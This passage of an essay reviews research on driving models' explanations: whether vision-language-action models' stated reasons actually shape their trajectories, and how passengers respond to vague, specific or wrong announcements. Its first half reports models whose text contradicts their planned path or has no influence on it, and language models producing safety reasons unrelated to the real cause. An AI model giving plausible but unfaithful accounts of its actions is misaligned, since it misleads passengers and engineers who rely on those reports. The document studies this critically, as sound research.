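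In early versions of Braoui and colleagues' system, the car either stopped too far from red lights and crossings or learned to drive through them. They fixed this by adding a virtual car of zero length at the stop line whenever the light is yellow or red or a pedestrian is crossing, so the network can treat every stop as a matter of following another car. On an otherwise empty road, the explanation "because the light is red" would still be right about the system as a whole, since the red light makes the software add the virtual car. But the network may be responding only to the virtual car. An engineer would need to know this if the car ever ran a red light, because the software might have failed to add the virtual car.

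Because the network has only eight inputs, an engineer could easily check this by changing the light from red to green, leaving the other seven numbers alone, and seeing whether the network still chose −2. A language model that could run this test and use the result would have some basis for citing the light. Otherwise the model is guessing, much as Waymo's assistant would have to, though the model has far better information about the road than the assistant does.

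Braoui and colleagues want the explanations to be clear and reassuring, and describe them as "safety-oriented". This probably adds to the problem, because a language model instructed to justify the action by safety would produce a safety reason even if the network had slowed down because of some quirk of its training.

### One network for words and driving

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces both text and driving commands. Many such models produce the text first, then use it as part of the input for generating the trajectory. Developers hope this will improve the driving and let people read the reasons for it.

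Wayve, a British company, worked towards this in two steps. LINGO-1 (2023) commented on the driving and answered questions about it but didn't control the car. Wayve trained it partly on the commentary of drivers who spoke as they drove, a method close to the one used for Frogger. LINGO-2 (2024) produced a trajectory as well as a commentary, and Wayve tested it on public roads.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) relies more on the text. One component first produces a sentence that links a manoeuvre to a cause, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." A second component then uses the first component's output to generate a trajectory. NVIDIA has since released Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained further with reinforcement learning.

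Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the general design as a product of two probabilities:

π(*a*, *z* | *o*) = π(*z* | *o*) × π(*a* | *z*, *o*)

Here *o* is what the car observes, *z* is the text, and *a* is the trajectory. The first factor is the probability of the text given the observation, and the second is the probability of the trajectory given both. Nothing in the formula makes the network use *z*. If the network doesn't use it, the second factor is π(*a* | *o*), and the text has no more influence on the trajectory than a post hoc rationale would, even though it came first.

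CW-Net avoids this by giving its scoring layer only the concepts. That would be hard to do with ordinary sentences, because "slow down for the cyclist" doesn't specify where the kerb is. A planner that uses such sentences also needs the images, which may already contain all the information it needs.

Foutter and colleagues therefore distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the network chose its action. Text could be functional without being faithful. For example, training a network to describe scenes might improve its perception even if its trajectories never depended on the descriptions.

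### Changing the words

Researchers can test whether the text affects the planned trajectory by editing the text before the network plans and measuring how far the trajectory moves. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, did this with a model they had trained on about 50,000 examples of real driving. They replaced the decision in the model's text with an incompatible one from another scene. The model's planning score over three seconds barely changed, from 92.56 to 92.39.

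They also trained versions of the model with some of the information missing. A version that produced no reasoning scored 92.58, and one with neither reasoning nor images scored 92.92. A version that kept both but lacked the car's current motion, recent path and navigation goal scored only 54.56. The model had apparently learned to continue whatever the car was already doing. When the researchers mirrored the car's recent path left to right, the text could argue correctly for a left turn while the planned path went right. They found this kind of contradiction in every sample they tested.

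A car's recent motion is a very good guide to the next three seconds, so this test may make it unusually easy for a network to do without reasoning. Song and colleagues also trained most of the models themselves. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, instead tested four models that others had released. Because a network may respond to any change in wording, they compared each edit *T* with a paraphrase that kept the meaning:

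Δ = (movement after *T*) − (movement after the paraphrase)

"Movement" is the average distance between the original planned path and the new one. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. These are the results in metres for three of the models, on the same set of 349 driving events:

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.005 |
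| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Swap in a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Rewrite the decision | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Blank the cameras, for scale | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA needs some text in the usual place, but what the text means matters much less. Alpamayo-1.5 depends more on the text's meaning than on its presence. Deleting the text moved the path hardly any further than paraphrasing it did, while changing the decision stated in the text moved the path by about half a metre or more.

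Manalu and colleagues emphasise that even the largest effect on Alpamayo-1.5 is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh, because blanking the cameras hides the whole road, while the edit changes one decision. Rewriting the decision also moved the end of the path by about two metres, which could put a car in the wrong lane. The tiny effect of deleting the text doesn't prove that the text normally does nothing, since either the images or the text may be enough to produce the same path. The results suggest that the text has some influence on Alpamayo-1.5 but is far from controlling it.

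The researchers also checked whether the unaltered text matched the path. When AutoVLA's text called for a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 66 of 74 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, it did so in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. Some of these mismatches may be less serious than they look, because on a bend to the right, a small move to the left can still end to the right of where the car was pointing. But across all the scenes, the median endpoint of paths with "left" in the text was only a centimetre from that of paths with "right".

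AutoVLA's text usually matches the direction of its path but has little influence on the path, probably because both depend on the same inputs. Alpamayo-1.5's text influences its path more but is a poor guide to the path's direction. A single score for how closely text and driving are related would hide this difference.

In another test, Manalu and colleagues edited objects out of the camera images. The new text never mentioned a removed object, so it did depend on what was in the images. But the path didn't always change when the text did. In one scene, the text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while the path stayed about the same.

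*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can answer questions about causes in traffic. It divided the things in each scene into those that affect the car now, those that soon could, such as a pedestrian by a crosswalk, and those that are merely visible. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 got 36.9%, although the researchers marked answers wrong if their software couldn't read them. Across the models, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the planned paths (correlation −0.1).

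This means that a model's skill at answering causal questions doesn't indicate how well it plans, but it doesn't show whether a particular model uses its own text. Chembu and colleagues tested that by giving Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory rationales. Its trajectory didn't change, but they tried this in only one scene. Manalu and colleagues did find an effect, and their experiment is better evidence because it was larger.

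### When the words override the road

In *GridDriver*, Winter, Engel and colleagues (2026) describe a network that can produce its explanation before or after the trajectory. To test whether the words influence the trajectory, they put the explanation first and edited it. A false warning about a pedestrian shortened a moving car's planned path over three seconds by 0.49 metres, and the same warning shortened it by 0.46 metres when there really was a pedestrian. Inserting "Road ahead is free" lengthened a stopped car's path by 0.64 metres when the road was free and by 0.55 metres when it was blocked.

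The words clearly affect this network's plans, but that doesn't make them true. If the network wrongly produced a warning about a pedestrian and slowed down because of it, the explanation would be faithful but false. Some of the effect also has little to do with the words' meaning. For example, a generic sentence lengthened a stopped car's path by nearly a metre. Winter and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate explanations with a car starting to move.

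The network also ran in a research car on public roads, where it planned but didn't steer. It produced each trajectory before the explanation shown on the screen, so the explanation could not have influenced the plan it described. Speed is one reason for this order. The system made about nine plans a second, and a complete sentence took about 150 milliseconds in a separate test, too long to finish before each plan.

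A reviewer compared explanations for 200 scenes with the camera images and found 80% of them fully correct. That figure measures whether the explanations accurately described the scene and the car's behaviour, but an accurate description can still give the wrong cause. Winter and colleagues show one failure in which the car slowed near a dead end caused by construction. The explanation gave a moving vehicle as the cause, although the cars around it were parked.

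### Training the words and the plan to agree

Another model, MindDrive, produces a decision in words along with its trajectory. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) found that the decision contradicted the planned trajectory in 83.5% of frames. In one simulated run, the text described keeping to a slow or moderate speed while the plan was to accelerate, and the car hit a pedestrian. The percentage depends on fairly fine distinctions, since any change of more than 1 metre per second counts as slowing down or accelerating. For yielding alone, meaning stopping or slowing down, the contradiction rate was 19.8%.

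Zhang and colleagues think networks learn to ignore the words they produce because ordinary training data contain only one correct action for each scene, which the network can work out from the images alone. Their system, Commit2Drive, chooses one of four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and a target, such as the speed to reach. In training, the researchers supplied a trajectory for every decision that would be safe and legal in the scene. Because the images were the same for each decision, the network had to use the decision to produce the right trajectory.

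On ten routes, this reduced contradictions to 1.8% of frames. When the researchers forced the system to make a different decision, the trajectory followed the new decision at least 99% of the time, compared with at most about 30% for MindDrive. In a separate comparison, leaving out the alternative trajectories raised contradictions from 2% to 25%.

This is strong evidence that the decision controls the plan. But "slow down to 5 metres per second" only describes the car's planned action, and a passenger who asks why would still want to hear about the cyclist. The car also replans constantly, so its later actions differed from its stated decision in 52.4% of frames. The system comes closer to giving a reason when a hand-written rule issues the decision instead of the language model, for instance to stop or slow down at a red light. If that rule triggered the stop, "because the light was red"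 states what the decision depended on.

Other researchers reward agreement between explanation and action during training. *WorkDrive* (2026), which deals with roadworks, rewards a model when the manoeuvre in its text matches the curve of its planned path. Foutter and colleagues check the whole chain of reasoning. Their model describes the scene, justifies a move, names a manoeuvre and produces a trajectory. A second model, Pinocchio, checks five links in this chain, including whether the description fits the images and whether the trajectory fits the justification.

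They tested the result on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, with Google's Gemini as the judge. Before this training, 27.7% of the model's outputs were consistent throughout. Training only for accurate trajectories raised this to 43.4%, and adding rewards from Pinocchio raised it to 61.4% but slightly reduced accuracy. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A network could compute its trajectory directly from the images and produce an explanation that fits it.

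They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model's text and trajectory both responded appropriately in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper calls this a 1.6-fold improvement, but with so few scenes it amounts to about five successes against three.

### Reasoning copied from a planner

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, trace the problem to the training text, which people or other models usually write after the event. They instead ran planners that follow hand-written rules in simulation, recorded which rules applied, which options each planner evaluated and which it selected, and turned the record into text. They then trained a driving network to produce both this text and the planner's trajectory. With three cameras, the network's average trajectory error over three seconds was 0.26 metres, compared with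 0.47 metres for a version trained without the text.

The text helped a lot here, although Song and colleagues found no benefit. One of the paper's examples suggests why. A car is travelling at 4.34 metres per second towards a red light and, according to the text, braking at 0.28 metres per second squared. The planner works in steps of half a second. In the first step the car covers 4.34 × 0.5 = 2.17 metres, and braking reduces its speed to 4.2 metres per second. In the next step it covers another 2.1 metres, for a total of 4.27. These distances match the first two points of the trajectory, so a network that had learned to produce the text could get most of the path from it by simple arithmetic.

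That makes the text useful to the network, but it doesn't prove that the network uses it. Gao and colleagues call the reasoning faithful "by construction". This is true of the rule-based planners, whose text and trajectories came from the same calculation, but the network has only learned to imitate both. They report no test in which they edited the text and checked whether the path changed. A simple test would be to change the braking from 0.28 to 2.

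Some developers are moving away from readable text. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, argues in *XCoT-VLA* (2026) that long explanations are too slow for real-time control, and replaces them with two to six special tokens that feed into the trajectory. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) replaces the text with a learned code for possible actions and their outcomes, and reports better trajectories than with written reasoning. Such codes may well influence the driving more than sentences do. But passengers can't read them, so something else would have to translate them, and the translation could also be unfaithful.

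### People invent reasons too

People often get their own reasons wrong too, so it may seem unfair to fault machines for this. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that position had affected their choice.

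In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed the swap in at most about a quarter of these trials. When they didn't notice, they often explained the choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the substituted face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

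Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people report why they did something, they often rely on general ideas about what usually causes such behaviour. Observers who had only a description of the situation tended to give the same reasons as the participants. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a driver who says she braked for a red light may be inferring the reason post hoc from what usually makes drivers brake, as a BDD-X annotator does for another driver.

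However, these experiments involved choices that hardly mattered, and causes or tricks that people had no reason to look for. They don't show that a driver who brakes for a child is usually wrong about why she braked. Her intention to avoid the child also guides what she does next, such as waiting until the child is safely on the pavement. The shoppers mentioned the quality of the stockings only after choosing, when there was no further action for that reason to guide.

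John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that since people accept everyday explanations of official decisions, it is a double standard for policymakers to demand much more from algorithms. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes justified. They described two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and said this had consequences for automated transport in particular.

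There are good reasons to side with Günther and Kasirzadeh and hold a car's explanations to a stricter standard than a driver's. People know roughly how other people go wrong, because they make similar mistakes themselves, but a network may brake for a pattern of pixels that no driver would notice. The same network may also drive thousands of cars, so one false explanation could hide the same fault in all of them. A stricter standard is also easier for a machine to meet, because engineers can replay a stop with one thing changed as often as they like, which nobody can do with a driver's memory.

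Some of these systems fail even the lenient standard, so the dispute makes no difference to them. As Zerilli has defended it, that standard still requires an explanation to track what the system does. When Alpamayo-1.5's explanation gave a move to the left or right, the model went the other way about half the time, and a person who did that would soon lose all credibility. The dispute matters more for a model like AutoVLA, whose words usually match its path but have little influence on it. A passenger could reasonably use those words to predict which way the car will go, but an engineer who wants to stop it braking for shadows would need to know what the path depends on.

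## What explanations do for passengers

When a driverless taxi slows down and a voice announces "Slowing for a cyclist", the passenger may relax because they learned something about how the car drives, or just because they liked hearing a calm and competent voice. Researchers who test explanations on riders mostly ask them how they feel, which doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Understanding and the feelings that resemble it

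A passenger understands why a car braked to the extent that they can predict when it will brake again and answer "what if" questions about the stop. This does not require knowing anything about neural networks. A passenger who understood why the taxi braked for a tree's shadow would expect it to brake at the next shadow of the same kind, and would know that it would have driven on if the sun had gone behind a cloud.

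A passenger can feel informed, feel safe or trust the car without knowing what it will do next. They may feel informed because a voice keeps talking, feel safe because the ride is smooth, or trust the car (be willing to rely on it) because a friend does. These states are easy to mistake for understanding.

Calibrated trust is harder to measure than trust. Suppose an explanation raises people's trust from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale, both in a taxi that drives well and in one that often fails to detect cyclists. The explanation has not made people better at telling which taxi is more reliable. Researchers have to test an explanation with cars that differ in reliability to find out whether it calibrates trust.

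Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, use three levels from research on situation awareness: perceiving what the car is doing, comprehending why, and projecting what it would do if the scene changed. They suggest that passengers may care less about projection because they are more concerned with the scene they are in. That may be true of what passengers ask for, but there is little evidence that a passenger understands why the car stopped if they can't say what it would have done on a clear road.

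### Announcing the action or the reason

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports one of the best-known experiments on what a car should announce. In a driving simulator, 64 Stanford students drove themselves, but the car braked automatically for sudden hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. Just before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the rest heard nothing.

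Students who heard only the action strayed over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 for those who also heard the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to their own steering. The groups didn't differ significantly on any of the other five measures of driving, which included collisions. Students who heard a reason also rated the car higher on a combined score for being intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable (24.3 compared with 21.4).

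The results on drivers' feelings are harder to use because the paper's description conflicts with its scores. According to the paper, drivers felt worst when they heard both the action and the reason, and best when they heard the reason alone. But a higher score is meant to indicate better feelings, and the drivers who reportedly felt worst have the higher average, 15.57 compared with 11.75. This matters because Atakishiyev and colleagues, for example, cite the experiment as evidence that explanations can overload drivers.

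Koo and colleagues measured only drivers' attitudes and driving, although the paper's subtitle refers to improving "driver understanding". The message "Obstacle ahead" is an incomplete explanation because drivers have to infer that the car is braking for the obstacle. That inference was safe in the simulator, where the car braked automatically only for real hazards. If a car braked for a shadow, its driver would make the same inference and be wrong. The clearest benefit, better steering, is irrelevant to taxi passengers.

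*Understanding User Needs in Automated Vehicle Explanations* (2025) comes closer to a passenger's situation. Seventeen licensed US drivers watched three short videos filmed from inside an automated car, then gave interviews. Five heard only the car's actions, such as "Rerouting", five heard only the reasons, such as "Severe accident ahead", and five heard both. The other two heard no explanations, and one of them compared the experience to being kidnapped.

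Four of the five people who heard only actions said they had to work to make sense of what the car was doing. Everyone who heard only reasons liked knowing what the car had noticed, but two of them pointed out that the same reason could lead to different actions. A passenger who hears only that there is a severe accident ahead may not be able to predict whether the car will stop, slow down or change its route. All five people who heard both were positive, although three thought the amount of information could become too much in busy places.

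These interviews can show what bothers people but not how common each complaint is. The interviewees also described their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they could predict what the car would do next. Still, the results are compatible with the larger literature. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a review of 59 articles, concludes that explaining the car's reasoning is more effective than describing its actions.

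### Vague wording and exposed mistakes

A company that decides to give reasons still has to choose how specific to make them. If the software mistakes a car for a van, "A vehicle is ahead" is still true, but "A van is ahead" is false, and a passenger can discover the mistake by looking out of the window.

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested how such mistakes affect passengers. Thirty-nine people in virtual-reality headsets each took three automated rides of about four minutes through a simulated city. A voice announced objects on the road and gave reasons for the car's actions. The wording was vague on one ride, where a pedestrian was a "road user" and a red light was a "traffic sign", and specific on the other two. One of the specific rides had 1 wrong explanation out of 22, and the other had 12 out of 24. The researchers varied the order of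 the rides and used a different route for each.

After each ride, people rated their feelings on seven-point scales. They could also press a button during the ride whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Average result | Vague | Specific, about 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
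| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

People felt about as safe with vague explanations as with specific ones that were nearly all correct, although the researchers had expected them to feel safer with vague ones. They felt less safe when half the specific explanations were wrong than when only one was. They were also more anxious on the half-wrong ride than on either of the others. Their wish to take over was clearly stronger on the half-wrong ride than on the vague one, but not clearly stronger than on the ride with one wrong explanation. Their average feeling of safety was a full point higher on the vague ride than on the half-wrong one, but this difference was not statistically significant.

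Detail can lower people's sense of safety simply because it gives them more chances to catch a mistake. Suppose the software gets the type of object wrong 5% of the time, independently on each occasion, and the voice makes 22 announcements. With specific wording, the probability that a passenger hears at least one mistake is:

1 − 0.95²² ≈ 0.68

If every announcement uses only "vehicle" or "road user", the probability may be close to zero, though the software makes just as many mistakes.

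The car in the experiment never drove badly. The researchers added the mistakes only to its explanations. The passengers' worry therefore seems unnecessary on those rides, but a passenger doesn't know that the mistakes are harmless. Cyclists move differently from pedestrians, and a car that keeps confusing them might misjudge how soon one of them will reach its lane. A passenger who hears the wrong label half the time has good reason to be nervous.

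After the half-wrong ride, 25 of the 39 passengers complained of implausible explanations. One wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to make sure the car was doing the right thing. After the vague ride, another passenger mistook vague wording for good perception, feeling that the car had "a better understanding of the surroundings" because its explanations were correct. "Road user" would have been just as correct if the software couldn't tell a cyclist from a pedestrian.

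Omeiza and colleagues didn't test whether passengers could predict what the car would do. Their experiment also can't show whether faithful explanations work better than merely plausible ones. The explanations came from a separate model that had learned to predict driving actions, with fixed rules as a backup, and the researchers edited the explanations afterward.

### Wrong words and good driving

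In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at wrong explanations. They showed simulated driving videos online to 232 people in the United States, whose average age was about 24. Each person watched nine scenes, each in three versions. In one scene, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another version gave the wrong reason by replacing the pedestrian with a cyclist. The last version also got the action wrong, saying that the car was merging right when it was braking.

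People had less confidence in the driving when the explanations were wrong, even though the driving was identical in all three versions. On a scale from 0 to 10, confidence averaged 5.16 with correct explanations, 3.68 when the explanation gave the wrong reason, and 2.84 when it also misstated the car's action. Satisfaction with the explanation fell from 6.38 to 3.13 to 2.20 across the same versions. The share of answers in which people would rely on the car instead of taking control fell from 37% to 24% to 16%.

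Bad explanations made people think less of the driving, which surprised the researchers. Whether people were wrong to react this way depends on where the explanation came from. If it was based on what the perception software detected, calling a pedestrian a "cyclist" is evidence of a fault in the system that drives the car. If a separate language model generated it from a camera image, the driving may be fine. Passengers usually can't tell which is the case, so it seems reasonable for them to lower their confidence somewhat.

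People also seemed to care about what would have happened if the car had done what a wrong explanation described. Among explanations that gave the wrong action, those describing a manoeuvre that would have caused a crash lowered confidence by a further 0.45 points. This too is sensible if an explanation might indicate what the car is about to do.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because seeing the same scene three times with different explanations makes the mistakes hard to miss. It also had no version without explanations, so it can't show that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Kaufman and colleagues found no overall change in participants' general trust in autonomous vehicles after the experiment, but participants felt they understood less well why such vehicles make their decisions.

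Most importantly, people could see these mistakes. Someone watching a pedestrian cross the road will not accept an explanation that calls the pedestrian a cyclist, but they could not check an invented story about a child hidden behind a van. A company that judged its explanations by passengers' ratings would learn to avoid the mistakes passengers notice, and might never discover the others.

### A quiz about crashes

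*What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Molaei, Robert and Banovic, 2025) tested what people knew as well as how they felt. In its first study, 17 people watched driving videos and typed questions to what they thought was the car, but a researcher was typing the replies. The participants asked more than 300 questions about what the car had detected and how it worked, and after an incident they often challenged its decision.

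In the main study, 83 people watched six 30-second videos of crashes and near-crashes. One group saw only the videos. A second group also read an explanation after each video, a third could question a chatbot based on GPT-3, and the last had both. Everyone then took a multiple-choice quiz about each scene.

The median score was about 57 with no explanation and 58 with the chatbot alone, which was not a significant difference. It was 65 with the written explanation, with or without the chatbot.

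The chatbot's answers to questions about the scenes were about 95% accurate, because the researchers had given it detailed notes on each video. But only 42% of the questions from people who had the chatbot alone were about the scene, apparently because they didn't know what to ask. This is a good argument for volunteering a basic reason after an unusual manoeuvre, then answering any further questions in conversation.

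People who had both the chatbot and the text also scored slightly higher on a separate test of knowledge about AI, with a median of 68 compared with 64 for people who had neither, but this may have been chance. The chatbot was much less dependable on general questions, with an accuracy of 61% for people who had only the chatbot and 48% for those who also had the text. Every participant wrongly answered that autonomous vehicles can't recognise a vehicle stopped in front of them, perhaps because they had just watched six crashes and near-crashes.

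The scene quiz is better evidence than a rating, but it doesn't test whether people understand the car well enough to predict what it will do or answer "what if" questions. The researchers based the quiz on the same expert notes they used for the explanations, so someone could do well by remembering what they had read, without being able to say what the car would do at the next junction.

The videos showed people driving, but the researchers told participants that they came from an autonomous vehicle. The first-person explanations attributed to the car were based on experts' notes about the human drivers. The explanations accurately described what happened, but they couldn't be faithful to a planner's decisions because there was no planner. The study supports giving people a written account of an incident, but it can't establish that such an account would help them understand a real autonomous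 vehicle.

### Comfort or information

Anyone who writes a taxi's announcements faces a conflict between reassuring passengers and informing them. It can be put as an argument:

1. Vague explanations reassure passengers, partly because passengers can hardly ever catch a mistake in them.
2. Specific explanations inform passengers, because they rule things out and passengers can check them against the road.
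3. Reassurance without information is the same whether the car is working well or badly.
4. Trust based on that reassurance will therefore be too high whenever the car is working badly.

So vague explanations can lead passengers to trust a car more than they should.

The evidence supports only a weak version of the first premise. In Omeiza and colleagues' experiment, vague explanations were more reassuring than explanations that were wrong half the time, but no more reassuring than specific ones that were nearly all correct. If this holds in real cars, companies with bad perception software gain the most from being vague, while those with good software lose little by being specific. That makes the conflict worse, because passengers would get the least information from the cars they had most reason to worry about.

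The second premise is also too simple, because not every detail is informative. If a planner treats cars and vans alike, telling a passenger that the vehicle ahead is a van doesn't help them predict what the taxi will do. But if the taxi has stopped at a red light, the explanation "traffic sign" omits that the light is red, and the taxi will move only when that changes. The vague ride in the experiment combined both kinds of omission, so its results can't show which matters, though one passenger did ask to hear whether the light was red or green.

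The "what if" test suggests that an explanation should be as specific as the decision it explains, rather than as detailed or as vague as possible. If the planner stops for anyone on a crossing, "Stopping because someone is on the crossing" is specific enough. It is true even if the software has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist, and the passenger can still predict that the car will stop for the next person. If the planner gives cyclists more room than pedestrians, the announcement for that manoeuvre should mention the cyclist.

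A designer might argue that a passenger who can't brake or steer mainly needs comfort, and that a list of the software's small mistakes would only cause worry. *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2025) partly supports this view. It compared rational explanations, affective explanations (which appeal to feelings) and no explanation in an online experiment with 270 people, and concluded that affective explanations are valuable. But people were also more satisfied with explanations during emergency braking than in calmer scenes, which the researchers took as a sign that people strongly want information at such moments.

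The designer's reply works for the last second before a collision, when no announcement can help. Most emergencies last longer. Suppose a taxi loses its rear sensors and stops in the middle lane of a motorway at night. The message "Stopping for your safety" might keep the passenger calm, which matters a lot if they would otherwise open the door into traffic. But the passenger also has to decide whether to stay belted in, call support or prepare to leave. For that they need to know that the car can't detect what is behind it and won't move again without help. They would be better off with those facts and a clear instruction than with reassurance alone.

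The reply also leaves out that passengers, who can't control the car, can decide after the ride whether to ride in one again. Comfort from vague announcements would influence that decision however well the car had performed. The designer could answer that passengers should look at crash statistics instead. This is right for overall safety, since passengers learn almost nothing from twenty uneventful trips about an accident that happens once in a million miles. Misnaming a single van could even scare someone away from a car that drives more safely than they do.

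Yet a passenger can't learn from statistics how the taxi handles the awkward junction outside their house. If it hesitates there every morning, a specific explanation might reveal that it has trouble seeing past a hedge, and the passenger could ask for a pick-up round the corner. Passengers can use explanations of mistakes that affect the driving, even if they never touch the controls, though the designer is right that they don't need to know about every mistake.

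### When to speak and how often

The usual advice is for vehicles to explain an action before taking it. In DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan summarises research in which explanations increased trust only if they came before the action, and says that later explanations "don't seem to do much". The review of 59 articles also recommends explaining first, but calls for more research on the best timing.

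Robert's conclusion is about trust. A late explanation could still help a passenger understand what happened and predict the next stop, even if it had no effect on their trust.

An early explanation may also be impossible for a sudden stop. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, the seven words "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" take 2.8 seconds to say. A taxi doing 18 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in three seconds, so the sentence would end at almost the same moment the taxi stopped. To finish speaking before braking, the car would have to travel another 50 metres. Early explanations are practical for lane changes and new routes, which the car can plan ahead. In a sudden stop, the car can say a word or two at the time and the rest afterwards.

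*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on a real road, with an experimenter playing the part of the automated system. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, the passengers preferred explanations in critical and risky traffic to continuous information. They also trusted the car more when a windscreen display marked the objects around it. These findings don't show that passengers could predict the car's behaviour any better.

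People can also prefer information that doesn't help them. Wang (2024), in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested three voice assistants on 39 drivers in a simulator. The drivers preferred more information, but it may have slowed their responses to hazards. A taxi passenger doesn't have to respond to hazards, so too much information is more likely to annoy them than endanger them. It could still do harm if they stopped listening and missed an important announcement.

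A car can avoid overloading people by explaining only what they have missed. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, propose tracking where a driver is looking. If the car slows for a pedestrian, an explanation is redundant when the driver has already noticed the pedestrian but could be vital when the driver hasn't.

Announcing objects that the passenger hasn't looked at seems sensible when the software has correctly identified what is on the road. But if it has misclassified a shadow as a pedestrian, the system would announce a pedestrian who isn't there, because the passenger hasn't looked at one. Correcting a passenger's understanding of the road to match the planner's model has the same flaw.

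Another approach is to detect when passengers want an explanation. *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that data on passengers' bodily movement and physiology were among the best predictors of when they do. Such a system might offer an explanation to someone who has just been thrown against a seat belt, even on an empty road. But people don't always want an explanation when they need one, so it would be less useful to a passenger who was dozing while the car drifted towards a closed lane.

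### Riders who cannot see the screen

A spoken explanation may be a blind passenger's only information about the road. It could be just as important to someone who is asleep when the car brakes, or who has left their glasses at home. The experiments provide very little evidence about these riders. The 2025 interview study excluded anyone who reported a visual or hearing impairment. Koo and colleagues and Molaei and colleagues included only licensed drivers, which in practice rules out blind people.

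The results may not carry over to blind passengers, because sighted passengers catch mistakes by looking out of the window. A blind passenger who hears that a cyclist is crossing usually can't discover that it is a pedestrian. Wrong explanations might therefore make blind passengers less anxious than they made the people in Omeiza and colleagues' experiment, but only because the mistakes would go unnoticed. Blind passengers depend almost entirely on the company to get the explanation right, since they can't partly make up for a vague or false one by looking.

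Blind passengers may need different information from sighted passengers. A sighted passenger who hears "Stopping because someone is on the crossing" can see how many people are waiting and guess how long the stop will last. A blind passenger can't, so they may want to hear when the crossing is clear and which side of the car the kerb is on.

Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest braille displays and conversation for riders who can't see the scene clearly. They also point out that these riders may ask a question based on a mistake, such as why the car is turning left when it is turning right. The system should correct the mistake instead of inventing a reason for a left turn. This is a good test for any assistant built on a language model, since these models can easily produce a plausible reason for turning left.

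### What videos, simulators and real roads can show

The experiments differ in how close they came to testing understanding:

| Study | People and setting | What the researchers measured | Closest thing to a test of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | 64 drivers in a simulator | Feelings, acceptance of the car, driving errors | None |
| *Understanding User Needs in Automated Vehicle Explanations* | 17 people watching videos | Opinions and feelings, in interviews | People's own descriptions of what they understood |
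| Omeiza and colleagues | 39 passengers in virtual reality | Felt safety, anxiety, wish to take over, eye movements | None |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 232 people watching videos | Comfort, willingness to rely on the car, satisfaction, confidence | A rating of their own understanding |
| Molaei and colleagues | 83 people watching videos | Knowledge of the scene and of AI, workload | A quiz on the facts of each scene |

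None of the five studies tested whether people could predict what the same car would do in a new scene. According to MIT News, the online studies of CW-Net, the planner that decides through named concepts, did test this, and its explanations helped people predict what the car would do.

Videos are good for isolating the effect of explanations because everyone watches the same driving. This let Kaufman and colleagues be sure that the explanations, not the manoeuvres, had lowered people's confidence. But the viewers knew they were safe at home, and anyone who said they would take control was guessing what they would do in a moving car.

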